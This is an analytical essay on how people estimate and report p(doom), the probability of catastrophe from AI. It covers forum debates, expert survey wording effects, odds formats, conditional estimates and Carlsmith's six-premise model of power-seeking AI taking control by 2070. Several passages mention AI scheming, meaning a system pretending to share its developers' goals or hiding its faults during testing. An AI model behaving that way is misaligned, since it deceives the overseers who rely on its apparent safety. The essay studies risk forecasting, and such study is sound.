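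Low figures can mislead too. The critic has met people who give a low p(doom) because they think racing ahead would be so obviously dangerous that humanity will surely stop. They believe AI is extremely dangerous, but their low number makes it sound safe. If enough people hear it and stop worrying, humanity may never show the caution that the estimate depended on.

One reply is that a forecast already allows for what the forecaster will do. A LessWrong commenter said he could put the chance of his saying "Zimbabwe" near zero because he was alone, typing, and had no plans to speak. Another compared AI risk to a school football team playing top professionals. The school's captain should try hard to win and look for unusual tactics, but would be foolish to expect to win. On a different thread, someone likened p(doom) to asking whether a country looks likely to win a war, which its citizens can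 reasonably do while they are fighting it.

These replies answer the strongest version of the objection, that a probability is meaningless if people can affect the outcome. Christiano's 15% is meaningful even though it accounts for people's efforts. The LessWrong critic accepted that people can have probabilities for things they control, but added that someone who makes a forecast without noticing their own power over the outcome can lose sight of that power. The school captain can't tell from his chance of winning which tactics to use, either.

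Others reply that hardly anyone has much power over the outcome. One commenter estimated that P(doom) would differ by less than 0.01 percentage points between their best and worst possible choices. Another person had tried to avoid exchanging numbers by arguing that it makes no sense to state a probability that depends on one's own actions. They admitted it was a good reply when asked whether they really thought they could personally shift the chance of the world ending by more than a couple of percent.

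The best response this person could think of was that many people's choices are linked. If thousands of people think about a decision in much the same way, they will tend to reach the same answer, so each might treat it as a decision for the whole group. One vote almost never decides an election, for example, but a voter might ask what would happen if everyone who reasoned like her stayed at home. Another commenter said that ignoring these links was a mistake typical of causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes.

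It is doubtful that human choices are linked closely enough. One sceptic on the thread said that almost no two decision procedures are correlated in the required way. Someone answered that procedures that share an origin or communicate with each other should be similar, as related animals are. The sceptic partly agreed, but guessed that the correlation falls exponentially as the procedures become more different. If so, two people who read the same newspaper and work in the same profession may still decide almost independently.

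The objection doesn't depend on linked choices, though. Lowering the probability that eight billion people die by 0.01 percentage points would save 800,000 lives in expectation, which is a good reason to act even if it hardly changes the forecast. The commenter's estimate was also about one ordinary person. A president or the head of a leading AI company could change the risk by much more, and they are among the people most likely to hear the number.

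People in these discussions offer only anecdotes about whether p(doom) makes people fatalistic. Yudkowsky, whose estimate is among the highest, still campaigns against building superintelligence. A forecaster on LessWrong reported that when their p(doom) rose from 70% to 80%, they thought harder about whether they were doing the most useful work, and when it fell to 60%, they felt more confident that their work could succeed. But someone who forecasts as a hobby and already works on the problem is a poor guide to how a newspaper reader would react.

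### Stating the condition

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposes a separate figure for the case where superintelligence is built soon with present techniques, because it treats how hard superintelligence is to handle as a fairly different question from how well humanity will handle it. It also suggests that separating the two questions would make the overall figure more a prediction and less an expression of mood.

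One commenter objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques. Developers will use whatever methods exist by then, and much of the disagreement is about whether those methods will be good enough. An estimate that assumes present techniques could therefore greatly overstate the risk. The commenter didn't mind the hypothetical question, but expected people to quote the answer as a prediction about the current path. Listeners couldn't correct for the mistake, because some people would give nearly the same figure for both questions and others would give very different ones.

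This is a real problem, and it could affect Christiano's 50% too if someone repeated the figure without the words "no effort". But it isn't a reason to prefer an unconditional number, which leaves out the condition from the start.

People who work on preventing AI takeover already use more detailed conditions. One commenter on the same post constantly thinks about the risk with and without scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing its own. The commenter also thinks about the risk if a leading AI company is responsible and three years ahead of its competitors. Another participant says the most valuable numbers are usually the probabilities of a bad outcome given some set of facts about misalignment and some strategy for dealing with it. This person often has to decide which possible futures to try to improve, which means estimating how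 much their actions would reduce the chance of takeover in each.

People can control some of the conditions in these examples but not others. A company can choose whether to use a lead for safety work, but nobody can choose whether training naturally produces scheming. If a researcher says takeover is far more likely with scheming than without it, that is a good reason to look for signs of scheming. If she says a three-year lead would greatly reduce the risk, that is a good reason to help a careful company get one, or to stop it from racing once it has one.

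One participant in a debate about slowing the approach to superintelligence suggested estimating a curve that shows how the chance of successful alignment changes with the number of years of lead developers are willing to use up. People who favour a controlled approach usually expect a good chance of success if humanity makes a reasonable effort. Sceptics tend to think it would go badly by default even then. In an invented example, one researcher might put the chance of success at 20% with no delay and 80% after three years, while another puts it at 5% and 15%. They could then discuss why they disagree about how much the delay would achieve. The participant said that a survey on this question was under way among people whose judgement they respected.

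Conditional questions can also help explain a surprising total. One forum commenter understood Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, to put the chance of misaligned AGI killing everyone by 2032 at about one in a million. The commenter asked him whether that was because AGI wouldn't arrive by then, because systems able to take over would take longer, because misalignment wouldn't be so serious, or because a takeover would leave some people alive. They also asked how likely a violent takeover would be if AGI did arrive by 2032. Someone who gives such a low figure because they think AGI is far off might support strict rules for when it comes, while someone who gives it because they think misalignment is a minor fault might consider those rules pointless.

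Even a well-defined conditional estimate can seem reassuring beside higher ones. One researcher presented an alignment plan and later called it objectively unacceptable. They had lost sight of how terrible a 10–20% chance of AI takeover is, because their own estimate had once been much higher and they spent a lot of time arguing with people whose estimates still were.

### The case for a bottom line

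Some people still defend giving an overall number. The commenter who considers it crazy never to give a bottom-line estimate of AI takeover thinks that estimates of when advanced AI will arrive matter more, because they bear more directly on decisions, while P(AI takeover) depends on the things being decided. But they say Yudkowsky has strong opinions about the chance of takeover, and they don't understand why he objects to people asking about it. Another commenter adds that anyone who works on preventing takeover should have a model good enough to produce a rough figure. A note in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, lists the probability of doom from AI takeover among concepts it describes as generally good, though none of them completely precise.

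*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that an overall figure can also help people notice a disagreement worth exploring by double crux, a method in which two people look for a claim that would change either one's mind about the dispute. If one person says 5% and another says 60%, they know they have something to discuss, but if both say 30%, they may wrongly conclude that they don't, as Maya and Ines might.

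Very high and very low totals are more informative than middling ones. Because P(a) × P(D | a) is only one part of the sum, it can't exceed the whole, so

P(D | a) ≤ P(D) / P(a).

Shapira says a debate on his programme between Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark gave his figure as above 90% and Ball gave his as below 0.1%. If Ball thinks there is at least a 10% chance that governments do nothing about AI, he must put the risk in that case below 1%, or his total would reach 0.1%. That explains a good deal about which policies he would support. If Tegmark thinks there is a 40% chance of a strong treaty, he can't give humanity more than a 25% chance of avoiding doom under one, because his figure leaves less than a 10% chance of survival overall.

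By contrast, if the total is 30% and a treaty is 40% likely, the risk under the treaty could be anything from 0 to 75%. The total is most useful as an argument against people at the extremes, which fits Shapira's reason for asking. It does little to help the many researchers in between, who need to know what would change the risk.

### Who estimates the conditions

Conditional estimates don't cover how likely the conditions are, and alignment researchers have no special knowledge of that. Christiano said that only one of his probabilities, the 15% for human-built systems, was really related to his day job. But that 15% includes a forecast of what governments and companies will do, which is outside his technical work. It would be sensible for alignment researchers to estimate the risk under each policy and for people who study governments to estimate how likely each policy is. The two groups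 would first have to agree on the policies in enough detail to be sure they meant the same ones.

Some of the people who know most about the conditions can also bring them about. The head of an AI company is well placed to estimate whether the leading companies will slow down, but her estimate will influence her competitors, and she may use it to justify her own plans. Separating P(a) from P(D | a) therefore doesn't remove the fatalism problem, but it does make it easier to see which of her estimates are about things she should decide rather than predict.

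The probability of doom "if governments sign a treaty" is also ambiguous. It could mean the probability in the worlds where they happen to sign one, or the probability if somebody persuaded them to sign one in our world. Suppose a forecaster thinks alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is easy, there is no risk. If it is hard, the risk is 60% without a treaty and 30% with one. She also thinks governments would be 80% likely to sign if alignment were hard, because frightening accidents would convince them, but only 10% likely if it were easy.

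A treaty is then a sign that alignment is hard. The chance that governments sign is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%, and the chance that they sign and doom follows is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 12%, so the probability of doom given a treaty is 12/45, or about 27%. The same calculation gives about 11% without a treaty. Yet the risk would be 15% if she could make governments sign regardless of any accidents, and 30% if she could prevent them from signing.

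So someone who, like Ines, thinks doom is more likely with a treaty than without one may still have good reason to campaign for the treaty. It depends on whether she expects the treaty to cause harm or only expects governments to sign it when things are already going badly.

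## How answers change with wording, format and day

A forecaster who has settled on an event, a deadline and a set of human responses may still give different probabilities on different days. Christiano warned readers that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Sometimes he has considered new evidence in between, but normally he hasn't, and the number is just an imprecise expression of what he believes.

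Christiano's joke about half a significant figure works quite well if taken literally. One digit can distinguish ten values, so half a digit can distinguish √10, or about three, which is enough for a third, a half and two thirds. In odds these are 1:2, 1:1 and 2:1, so each step is about one bit of log-odds. Kokotajlo's fall from 85% to 70% is about 1.3 bits. He attributed it to events, but someone who heard only the two numbers couldn't have told it from the drift Christiano describes.

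A commenter asked Christiano whether his daily answers were like samples scattered around a "true" credence. If so, he could report the average, 50%, or say that his answer usually falls between 33% and 66%. The average of nine days' answers would vary only a third as much as a single answer if each day's error were independent, but the errors probably aren't, since he would remember the previous day's answer. If he gave the range, listeners would know not to read much into a move from 50% to 40%.

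Neither would correct an error he makes every day. If he has missed an important argument, all nine answers will be off in the same direction, and the closer together they are, the more trustworthy they will look. Another commenter came closer to this problem by asking how much Christiano would expect his probabilities to change if he were a superforecaster, meaning someone with an unusually good record of predicting events, and reviewed all the public information. He can't predict the direction, because if he could, he should already have changed his probabilities, but he can estimate how much they would change. That estimate would help separate his own imprecision from what nobody knows.

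### The wording of the expert surveys

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, because it assigns different versions of a question to respondents at random. Katja Grace led its surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest took place in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

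Each version of the main extinction question asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause is future AI advances. In the second, it is human inability to control advanced AI systems. The third is the general version with a 100-year limit.

The general version can be compared with the previous round, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) described as the largest survey of its kind.

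| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median, general version | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, general version | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled while the mean rose by only about two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift among those near the middle can double the median. The doubling therefore does not mean that the typical researcher became twice as worried.

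The means are far above the medians because a minority give very high answers. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, by Hanania, reports that in December 2024 a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reported the 2023 median of 5% as the mean, but the real mean was more than three times as high.

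When AI Impacts pooled all three versions in December 2024, the mean was 18.2%, and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Since the general version alone had a mean of 18.3%, the other two combined must have averaged about 18%, though their individual means could still have been far apart.

In the 2023 survey, the version of the question about losing control had a median answer of 10%, against 5% for the other two versions. Catastrophes caused by an inability to control AI are only some of the catastrophes that AI advances could cause, so the narrower event can't be more likely. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs. The 2022 survey produced the same reversal. A likely explanation is that naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

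The wording of the question has a moderate effect. In the 2023 results, as quoted by IFLScience, the share of respondents who put the risk above about 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question. AI Impacts can fairly say that its headline result, a median of at least 5%, doesn't depend on the wording, but the results are less useful for judging whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

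The same researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive are much more sensitive to wording. In December 2024 they gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave 2098, 56 years later. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses that result to show how strongly framing affects expert surveys. Portfolio reports that the survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Occupations are made up of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

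The format of a question can affect the answer, as well as its wording. A survey can fix a date and ask for the probability, or fix a probability and ask for the date. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used both methods to ask when AI systems would have subjective experience. Among AI researchers, the median probability for 2030 was about 22% with fixed dates and about 8% with fixed probabilities. For 2050, both methods gave around 50%. The survey wasn't about p(doom), but asking for p(doom) within ten years also fixes the date, and fixing the probability instead might give a much lower figure.

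Comparisons between surveys are harder to interpret than these experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general extinction question for the audience of an event at Harvard, and the mean answer beforehand was 50.5%. The new version added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. But the audience had also chosen to attend, they weren't AI researchers, and more than two years had passed between the surveys. The wording may account for some of the difference from 16.2%, but there is no way to tell how much.

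An open question can give a different impression. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts results, since a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation. It shows that people may give a probability of extinction when asked for one, even if they wouldn't have raised the subject themselves.

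Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism of the AI Impacts survey's framing. People who already fear AI may also be more willing to answer such a survey. AI Impacts replies that its invitation doesn't mention risk, it pays respondents, and about 95% of those who start the survey finish it. It also found that in 2023 the median estimate among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

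That is good evidence that worried enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it is less clear what the 5% means. The lowest category included people who couldn't remember thinking about the subject at all, and they still gave a probability when asked. Some may have been reporting a belief, while others may have picked a small number that sounded reasonable.

The survey's answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. In December 2024, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed more slowly over the next five years, and another 34% said faster. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two surveys used different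 questions and different respondents.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make forecasts, found a far larger effect. It asked 912 college graduates for the probability that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude.

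Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 1 in 50 (2%) and 1 in 50 million. A government might make AI its highest priority if it believed the first figure, but could reasonably ignore the risk of extinction if it believed the second.

Commenters on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute's forum post about the research, asked whether the odds format or the examples had caused the drop. The follow-up changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. A later forum post suggested that both matter, because someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but not impossible will look for a number that sounds extremely low. On a percentage scale, which most people picture as running from 1 to 99, that might be 2%. But 2% is 1 in 50, which sounds very high beside a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, so the same person shown that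 example might say one in several million.

Even if the percentage scale raises answers, the lower figure isn't necessarily the true belief, because the lightning example could lower them. The respondent may have thought only "very unlikely" and translated that into whatever scale the survey used.

AI Impacts doubts that this undermines its own results. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would probably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it is hard to believe they were all trying to express tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject would be expected to notice if their first guess was a million times too high, but their figures were similar to other respondents' or slightly higher. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

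An employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought it had probably affected the public more than the experts and superforecasters in the institute's forecasting tournament. The experts mostly had views already, and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but it is a guess about groups that didn't take part in the follow-up.

These replies are reasonable about the middle of the distribution but less convincing about the bottom. AI Impacts accepts that many answers of 0% or 1% might be better expressed as tiny fractions of a percent. How much this matters depends on how one combines the answers. If everyone in the lowest quarter in December 2024 had said 1% but meant zero, correcting their answers would lower the mean by a quarter of a percentage point and leave the median unchanged.

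The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is more sensitive. Some people prefer it for combining estimates that differ by large factors. Suppose one researcher says 25% and another says 1%. The ordinary mean is 13% and the geometric mean is 5%. If the second researcher really meant one in a million, the ordinary mean is still about 12.5%, but the geometric mean drops to 0.05%. The choice of format can therefore change the geometric mean a hundredfold while hardly affecting the ordinary mean.

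*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing a 1-in-500 chance with a 1-in-700 chance may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. It recommends giving the same risk in several formats, such as 5% and 5 in every 100. A survey could similarly show a respondent who enters 2% that this means 1 in 50, compare it with a few common and rare events, and let her revise her answer. This might catch people who hadn't realised how large 2% is. Nobody yet knows which procedure is best for very small probabilities, and *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, which set out the institute's plans after the tournament, listed this question as a topic for future research.

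### Whether a feeling should become a number

Yudkowsky's third objection is that giving a p(doom) means forcing a rough intuition into a form that doesn't suit it. He thinks this "may do violence to your own mind", and says he doesn't make his own mind express itself in those terms. His fourth is that people are asked for a number even though most lack the basic training in calibration and prediction markets (markets where people bet on future events) that they would need to give a meaningful one.

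The percentage experiment supports both objections, at least for the general public. If changing the format and examples can lower somebody's answer by a factor of nearly a million, most of the answer's precision came from the question. Christiano has thought about the subject for years, and his answers vary much less from day to day. But he summed up his position by saying, among other things, that AI takeover "is a real thing that could happen, not an exotic or implausible scenario", and he didn't think his credences added much except as a way of quantifying that stance.

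He was agreeing with a commenter whose numbers were close to his own. The commenter took the match mainly as a sign of how uninformative explicit credences are in this area.

Another LessWrong reader also worried that people can give the same number but hold different beliefs, as Maya and Ines did. This reader thought numbers were more useful for an ordinary data science question, where people probably use similar models and will compare them if their results differ. The reader leaves numbers out of LessWrong posts because otherwise about half the comments would be about the number.

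Training might partly address the fourth objection. People can practise on hundreds of questions with known answers and learn, for example, that things they call 90% likely happen only 70% of the time. That would teach them to use the scale consistently, but it can't show whether they are overconfident about superintelligence, because there are no known outcomes to compare those forecasts with.

Nanda's refusal to give a number doesn't depend on the idea that credences distort thought. His lack of confidence in his answer isn't a sufficient reason, since he could have given a wide range and said that it might easily change. A better reason is his worry that quick numbers seem more important than they are. An interviewer is likely to print the number without the warning, as happened to Christiano. Refusing draws attention to the warning, but it leaves people guessing whether Nanda thinks the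 risk is 2% or 60%.

Some people on LessWrong think Yudkowsky's objection to numbers goes too far. One commenter had never seen a longer defence of the idea that putting numbers on things makes them harder to think about, and pointed to obvious benefits, such as being able to check whether several numbers are consistent. In the AI Impacts surveys, for example, the median probability was higher for doom from loss of control than for doom in general, even though the first is a narrower event. Nobody would have noticed this if researchers had called both "unlikely".

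Words also convey probabilities less clearly than numbers do. Some organisations standardise what their experts mean by assigning a range of percentages to each verbal term. Mandel and Irwin (2021) tested such schemes in an experiment with 1,202 people, reported in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*. People's interpretations agreed better with the scheme when they saw numbers, alone or with words, than when they saw only words. Seeing numbers also helped them tell low probabilities from high ones.

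*Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That sounds more alarming than the 22% he gave for takeover in 2023, but "meaningful" could describe a 3% or a 40% chance of something that terrible, so readers can't tell whether he has become more pessimistic or just expects the danger sooner. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that AI safety researchers will say the risk is "high" if asked, but that climate scientists say the same about climate change. The commenter dislikes p(doom) but concedes that asking for it usually gets people to reveal how bad they think things are.

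Numbers communicate a degree of belief better than words do, provided the speaker has one to communicate. Mandel and Irwin tested whether people understood a probability that somebody else had chosen. The graduates in the percentage experiment had to produce their own, which Yudkowsky thinks is the problem. The commenter who defended numbers suggested teaching people how numbers can mislead and adding written scenarios. That seems more sensible than giving numbers up, but a listener should put much less weight on a figure the speaker invented on the spot than on one the speaker has checked against other beliefs.

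### Counting the same evidence repeatedly

The average of many guesses is often more accurate than a typical single guess, because some guesses are too high and others too low, and the errors partly cancel. This works best when people guess independently. The LessWrong critic who thinks p(doom) encourages fatalism also thinks it makes guesses less independent, because people hear one another's numbers and adjust their own.

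Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena have each studied AI separately. Ruth's evidence suggests a 60% chance of doom, Omar's 10% and Lena's 20%. The average is 30%. Now suppose Ruth speaks first, and Omar and Lena each respect her enough to move halfway towards her before they answer. Omar says 35% and Lena says 40%. Somebody who averages the three stated figures gets

(60 + 35 + 40) / 3 = 45%.

Ruth's evidence enters the average three times, through her own answer and through half of each of the others'. It carries two thirds of the weight, and Omar's and Lena's carry a sixth each. Omar and Lena were reasonable to move towards her. If Omar thinks Ruth knows about as much as he does, doing so probably improves his own estimate. But anyone who then treats his 35% as new evidence is making a mistake.

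To avoid this, forecasters can distinguish two estimates. The inside view is what a person's own reasoning suggests, before adjusting for what others think. The all-things-considered view is the estimate after allowing for other people's opinions and one's own fallibility. Omar's inside view is 10% and his all-things-considered view is 35%. He should generally act on the 35%, but give the 10% to anyone averaging forecasts.

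A person's p(doom) can change greatly depending on whether it allows for their own ignorance. One critic on LessWrong can't tell a concrete story in which the development of superintelligence goes well without assuming some mysterious breakthrough, and says that in this sense their p(doom) is 100%. They want people to use that figure when averaging estimates. Their estimate falls a lot once they allow for their own ignorance. A newspaper that asked for their p(doom) without specifying which kind could print either number.

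A commenter objected that an outside perspective needn't come from other people's opinions. The commenter looks at past cases that might resemble the arrival of superintelligence, such as humans meeting Neanderthals, or the first governments to train a standing army and hope it wouldn't stage a coup. Choosing and weighing those cases is independent work, even if others have used some of the same ones. The critic accepted this but still thought people should try to keep the different kinds of estimate separate. That may be hard in practice, because someone who has spent ten years among people who think doom is likely can't easily work out what she would have believed without them.

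Christiano also called his published figures "all-things-considered", but he meant that they allowed for efforts to prevent disaster, so readers can't tell from the phrase how far he had adjusted them towards other people's estimates.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' general question five times each and averaging each model's answers. The models' estimates were much closer together than the researchers'. The models are an extreme case of shared evidence rather than 241 independent experts, because developers train them on overlapping collections of text. Those collections probably include news reports of AI Impacts' own surveys, so some of the answers may repeat the researchers' 5% and 10%.

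### Giving a range

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* proposes that people shouldn't state a p(doom) more precisely than their beliefs are credibly calibrated, and that most people should therefore give a range, from X% to Y%. The post recommends a range over phrases such as "probably not" because people interpret those phrases differently.

If a speaker says 23% today but would have said 15% yesterday, a range such as 10% to 40% is more honest. A range also largely addresses Nanda's worry about confidence, but it can introduce a new ambiguity. The speaker might mean that her answer varies between 10% and 40% from day to day, that it is 10% for extinction and 40% for any permanent catastrophe, or that it would be 10% with a treaty and 40% without one. In the last two cases, she should give both numbers and say what each refers to.

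The meaning of a range is less clear for a probability than for a length. If a surveyor says a field is 90 to 110 metres long, a better instrument could find its actual length, but there may be no true probability of doom to find. Someone who has to bet or choose a policy will also usually need to act as though they held a single figure within the range.

A range could have a clearer meaning if it showed how far someone expects her estimate to move, as in the question about Christiano's estimates. Suppose two people both say 30%. One thinks that after a year of study she would be equally likely to end up at 10% or 50%. The other has already studied the subject for years and expects to end up between 28% and 32%. Each should expect her future estimate to average 30%; otherwise she should change her current one. But the first has much more to gain from further study before she commits to a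 policy, and a listener could learn this if she gave her estimate as "10 to 50%".

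## Building the figure from a chain of steps

Someone who answers "10 to 50%" still hasn't said why. The usual remedy is to split the claim that AI will cause a catastrophe into premises, estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, and multiply. If the premises are A₁, A₂ and so on up to Aₙ, then

P(all n are true) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁).

The multiplication is a rule of probability, so nobody disputes it. People disagree about whether anyone can estimate the later factors, and about whether every premise on the list must be true for a catastrophe to happen.

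### Carlsmith's six premises

A much-discussed example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working at Open Philanthropy. He estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

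| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
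| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total falls most at premises 3 and 5. Carlsmith gave premise 3 only 40%, partly because he expected ordinary testing to expose many faults. A system could hide its faults by pretending to be safe, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be looking for. On premise 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the disempowerment of everybody. He still thought that a world in which AI had done that much damage would be in serious trouble.

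Carlsmith's 5% covers less than most people mean by p(doom). It leaves out dictators using obedient AI and anything after 2070. Someone who was certain of premise 1 but agreed with him about the rest would get about 8%. He also called the product a lower bound, since AI could take power without all six premises being true, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two to account for this.

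He was unsure of the number. With low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to expect powerful systems sooner, to think alignment was harder, or to be less confident that people would recover from early failures.

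### The multiple-stage objection

Yudkowsky thinks that calculations like this often go wrong, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Kaufman, 2016) quotes his explanation. His main example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had judged the later stages by what he already believed about Trump, when he should have imagined how his beliefs would change if Trump had just won all the earlier ones.

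Yudkowsky added that people often overlook other ways of reaching the same outcome. They also tend to choose middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

The structure of the argument makes a large difference. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten steps, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. Its probability is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Now suppose there are ten independent routes to the catastrophe, each only 10% likely, and any one of them is enough. Its probability is

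1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

Conditioning each step on the earlier ones matters just as much. Suppose there is an 80% chance that governments are incompetent, in which case all ten required steps happen, and otherwise none does. Each step is then 80% likely when considered alone, and catastrophe is also 80% likely. Someone who conditioned properly would give the first step 80% and each of the others 100%, but someone who gave every step 80% and multiplied them would get 11%.

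A pessimist who lists many ways for AI to kill everyone can overestimate the risk by treating them as independent, just as a sceptic can underestimate it by treating many steps as independent. If ten routes each have a 10% chance of leading to that outcome, but all do so in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is 10%, not the 65% that independence would give.

Nate Soares raised the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will drift towards a total of 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the method. Soares's own quick estimates gave about 69% for the six premises and 77% for a version with three, and he thought even the 77% was probably too low.

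Carlsmith wrote the three-premise version himself, and it also gave him about 5%. This match doesn't answer Soares, because Carlsmith deliberately made the two versions consistent and said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. If he had estimated them independently and were only drifting, the shorter chain should have produced a higher total. To reach 5%, the probabilities have to average about 36% in three steps (using the geometric mean), compared with 61% in six. A reader who had seen only the three premises might not have gone so low. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people the long or short version, as AI Impacts does with its survey wording.

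Rohin Shah wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers on the six premises without looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later thought should be about 4%. This is some evidence that Carlsmith's probabilities weren't eccentric, but it does little to answer Soares, because Shah used the same six steps and could have gone wrong in the same way.

Rob Bensinger started from the conclusion in his comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith's forum post about the report. He wrote that 5% means being about 95% confident that no such disaster will happen by 2070, but to him the world looked like one heading for that disaster. If the existing evidence couldn't raise the estimate above about 6%, he wanted to know what evidence would. He also thought that if the catastrophe was coming, a long and careful study shouldn't leave someone 94%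 confident that it wasn't, unless the method was flawed.

Bensinger anticipated the obvious reply. If an urn holds equal numbers of balls in seventeen colours, someone who has studied it for months should still be about 94% confident that the next ball won't be magenta, and they haven't made a mistake if it is. Bensinger's argument therefore gives readers a reason to examine Carlsmith's premises more closely, but it can't show that the method failed without a specific objection to one of them.

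### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith had discussed the fallacy in the report. He thinks treating a claim as a single step can hide how many things it requires. He told Soares that some predictions do need many steps, such as the prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The skill is to divide an argument into as many steps as it actually has.

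Kaufman also defends the method. Businesses use it to estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something, and he says it works much better there than guessing the final figure. But a business can measure how many people complete each step, and nobody can do that for the arrival of superintelligence. A commenter on Carlsmith's forum post offered a closer comparison, saying that good forecasters of world politics often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The longest chain the commenter could remember using had four steps.

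Carlsmith's defence on missing routes is fairly strong. Almost any story in which AI seizes power involves someone building a capable system, enormous damage, and people losing control for good. The exceptions he could think of were that people might build dangerous systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy systems that didn't look attractive. He told Bensinger that these made up no more than about half of the risk, which would put the total at 10% or so at most. When asked for routes that the premises left out, Soares mainly named accidental deployment, which Carlsmith had already listed. So missing routes might double Carlsmith's estimate, but they explain little of the gap between 5% and 77%.

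On conditioning, Carlsmith conceded more. He was sympathetic to Soares's argument that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone, and said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 because the two outcomes might be more closely linked than he had allowed. That premise applies only once AI has done terrible damage despite any earlier warnings, so people may be worse at dealing with it than one would otherwise assume. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 78% would bring the total to 10%, but he never said that this was what had changed by May 2022.

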